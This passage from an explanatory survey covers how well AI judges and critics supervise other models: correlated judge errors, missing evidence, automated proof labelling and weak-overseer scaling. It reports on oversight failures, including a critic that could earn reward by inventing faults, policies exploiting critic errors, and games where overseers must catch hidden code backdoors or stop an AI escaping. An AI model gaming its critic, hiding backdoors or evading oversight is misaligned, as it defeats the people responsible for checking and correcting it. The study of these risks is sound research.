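where *c*(observed) is how often two models agree, and *c*(expected) is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. With independent errors, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.)

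Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether answers by 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after adjustment for the judged model's accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen2.5 judge rated two models far too highly and ranked them in the wrong order. It rated a small Qwen2.5 model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, but they scored 41% and 51% respectively on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

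Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, and that people don't normally use these models to answer multiple-choice questions.

#### Adding more critics

A developer might hope to fix this by asking several critics from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

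*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For these three judges, that is 3/2.12, or 1.4.

Adding weaker judges can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate. A panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges by the same formula, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

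These studies cover written answers, so they don't show how similar a robot critic's errors are to those of the policy it judges. The risk of shared errors probably varies with the policy. A robot policy that maps camera images to gripper movements has little in common with a vision-language critic, while a phone agent may be built on the same model that judges it.

### Evidence that never reaches the critic

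Even a critic with no blind spots can judge only what it receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system retrieved three passages but answered that they did not allow an estimate. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them stated a price range.

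Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a collection of factual claims. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without the source text (guessing gives 0.5), while the worst reached 0.775 with it. Supplying the source therefore helped much more than paying for a better judge. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors found with the full text.

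A critic without the necessary evidence can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model answer requests with exact requirements, such as a word limit, and then revise its answers after comments from a judge that had not seen the requests. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, with no comments, raised it to 87%, and a correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. The comments did almost as much damage in a less extreme test, where the judge saw the request but not the requirements.

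The same limit applies to a robot critic that works from video. A more capable critic can use context to infer some of what the camera missed, but it can't detect a difference that left no trace in the recording.

### Where the correct answers come from

Almost every critic in the preceding sections learned from cases with a known answer. A simulator tracked how far the button had moved, a contractor had planted the bug, or a person had demonstrated the task successfully. Supervision is most valuable when no such answer exists, and the critic's training labels must then come from another source.

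One option is to start with expert labels and extend them by machine. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A critic then learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score was *s* and the critic predicted *s*′, the reward was

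1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

provided that the answer had the required layout.

As with other rewards based only on the verdict, a critic can earn the full reward here by predicting the right score for a flawed proof but inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the critic's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the proof's score. They then continued training the critic, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis.

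The meta-verifier made the critic's reasons more believable, raising the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the critic's accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also gave the quality marks, so some of the increase may reflect the critic learning to satisfy this particular model.

Kong and colleagues found that a similar reward improved verdicts somewhat. A critic trained only on verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one that also had to match the experts' reasons rejected 72.1%, but the test had only 94 proofs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) has an image critic draw a box around the fault. A simple rule can check the box's position, so no second model has to judge the explanation.

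#### Labels without experts

The meta-verifier's larger role was to make new labels. As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and marking them by hand became slow. Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The critic writes many separate analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, several times over. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
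3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets a 1.
5. The software discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

A low score requires a specific fault that several checks have confirmed, but a perfect score requires only that no analysis finds one. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, at least one of eight analyses will catch it 94% of the time. But if the critic doesn't understand that kind of fault at all, all eight will miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data with a perfect score.

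Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that a critic's repeated checks of the same proof are far from independent. In a single run, their critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only those that passed every time. If the errors had been independent, this rule would have rejected almost every invalid proof and accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. It actually rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, because the critic mostly gave the same verdict each time and kept missing the same faults.

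The policy's results are better evidence that the automatic labels are reliable. Human experts graded its best competition proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120. A critic with serious blind spots about this kind of mathematics would be unlikely to train such a policy. But for competition proofs, experts could label the first examples and grade the final results.

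#### Tasks without a single right answer

Giving a judge a known good answer may not help it assess open-ended work. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary of a news article in addition to the article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Many different summaries are acceptable, and the judge presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

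Comparisons from the critic cannot reveal its own bias either. If longer answers are often better, a critic that favours length would give the same verdicts as one that judged only quality when the longer answers were better still. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, so any correction for bias depends on an assumption. A few trusted labels can test that assumption, but someone has to provide them for each critic and each kind of task. In the paper's tests of 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, which is encouraging for that bias.

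### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

If a critic has to be at least as capable as the policy, there will eventually be no suitable critic for the most capable systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. They measured strength in Elo points, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They took each model's general rating from a public ranking of chatbots, measured its skill in each game separately, and fitted lines relating the two.

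The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the system is 400 general points above the overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two opponents | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden deliberately in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

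The figure for debate is not very reassuring, because a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time. The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90% chance each would have a 73% chance overall.

These numbers are rough. In the code matches, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% probably depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger models. The opponents were also instructed to deceive, whereas a robot policy is not, although training against a critic can still lead it to exploit the critic's errors.

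The slopes of the lines may be more informative than the percentages. In three of the games, greater general ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. Backdoor code, the game closest to code review, was the exception. Stronger attackers won that game more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

#### A critic as capable as the policy

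*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to how a policy is trained. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, the same model acts separately as a critic that agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model acts as the judge and assigns the label. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5%.

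Adding the critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so developers could find out in advance whether the critic was better than the judge. That comparison is much harder on tasks without such answers.

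Direct labels from a weaker model can also help a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained models on labels from smaller supervisors across 15 language tasks. The supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and the larger models were right 75.1% of the time before training. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the larger models to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when they trained on correct labels. They improved most on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. However, the supervisors had learned each task beforehand, so the experiment does not show that correct answers are unnecessary.

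A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a labeller, because a critic only has to suggest a helpful change. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trained strong models with critiques from weak models, and the strong models got better at following instructions and answering difficult science questions. It first filtered out poor critiques, which seems essential given the damage that ill-informed comments did in experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

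### What would show that judgement carries over

Researchers can't directly measure a critic's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer, but they can imitate the situation by withholding known answers from the critic. They would train it on easy cases, test it on progressively harder ones, and check its judgments against correct answers from a source independent of its training. If the critic stayed accurate as the cases got harder, it would deserve some trust on cases slightly harder than those tested.

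The test should also include attempts from newer policies, preferably ones trained against the critic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that a fixed set of answers is no substitute. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats performance on newer models' answers and performance on unfamiliar questions as separate issues.

Most existing tests use data similar to the critic's training data. Robot CriticGPT scored almost perfectly on new tasks, but these used the same simulator and labelling script as its training data. PhyCritic improved greatly on scenes like those it had trained on, but not at all on robot failures from another source. On proofs it had not trained on, Kong and colleagues' critic had a combined score of 82.1, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5, but these proofs came from the same collection as its training data.

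In some fields, the correct answer becomes known later. Code breaks or keeps working, and a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. A developer can record the critic's verdicts and compare them with these outcomes. This is slow, but it tests the critic on real cases that reviewers could not judge themselves at the time.

### Three levels of reliance

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what happens to the critic's mistakes.

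#### The critic advises a person

A critic doesn't have to be very accurate if a person issues every label and can recognise the critic's mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better on difficult questions than either the chatbot or people working alone.

A test of the critic should compare how accurately people label cases with known answers when they have the critic and when they don't. Some of these cases should be ones the critic gets wrong, to show whether people check its claims or simply accept them. Counting the critic's correct objections is not enough, because OpenAI's CriticGPT found many bugs but did not significantly help contractors choose the correct program. People may also become less careful when the critic finds nothing, and Trębacz and colleagues warn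 against treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

#### The critic labels and people check a sample

Here most of the critic's mistakes enter the training data, and the checks have to show whether there are too many. Random samples catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If 1% of the labels contain a particular error, 100 random checks will miss it 37% of the time, and 300 checks 5% of the time. The sample should therefore include extra cases with high rewards, as in the tests before training.

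It is tempting to check only cases on which several critics disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority view of 100 people. Checking disagreements would have exposed most of the panel's errors, but never these. (Some of the questions were ambiguous, so not all 29 were clear mistakes.)

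Spot checks can also correct the critic's estimate of how often a policy succeeds. If the critic accepts a share *m* of all attempts, and the checks show that it accepts a share *a* of successes and *f* of failures, the true success rate is

(*m* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

This correction reverses the formula used earlier to rank agents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that such a correction can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, especially when the critic is accurate and the success rate is near 50%.

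Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that once the policy is as good as the critic, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. If people would need to label 1,000 attempts to measure the policy precisely enough without the critic, they would still need to label at least 500 with it. In the paper's experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

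This limit applies only to measuring a policy, but the correction does not help with training, because it adjusts the average without fixing any of the wrong labels. A developer who finds a consistent error has to fix the critic or relabel the affected cases.

#### The critic's labels alone train the policy

When no people take part in labelling, errors appear only in the finished policy. The minimum evidence is therefore a complete training run followed by an independent test of the result. DeepSeekMath-V2 meets this standard for competition proofs, because the critic produced its labels without human help in the last rounds and experts graded the outcome. The robot arm that learned to move a bowl with Robometer's rewards also meets it, on a smaller scale.

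Such a result applies only to that kind of task and to policies of roughly that capability. A developer who moves to harder problems needs a new test, and the graders may find the policy's work harder to judge each time. Once they cannot grade it reliably even with the critic's help, success on an earlier test is not enough to justify training on the critic's labels alone. The developer could still use the critic to point out faults that people can confirm.
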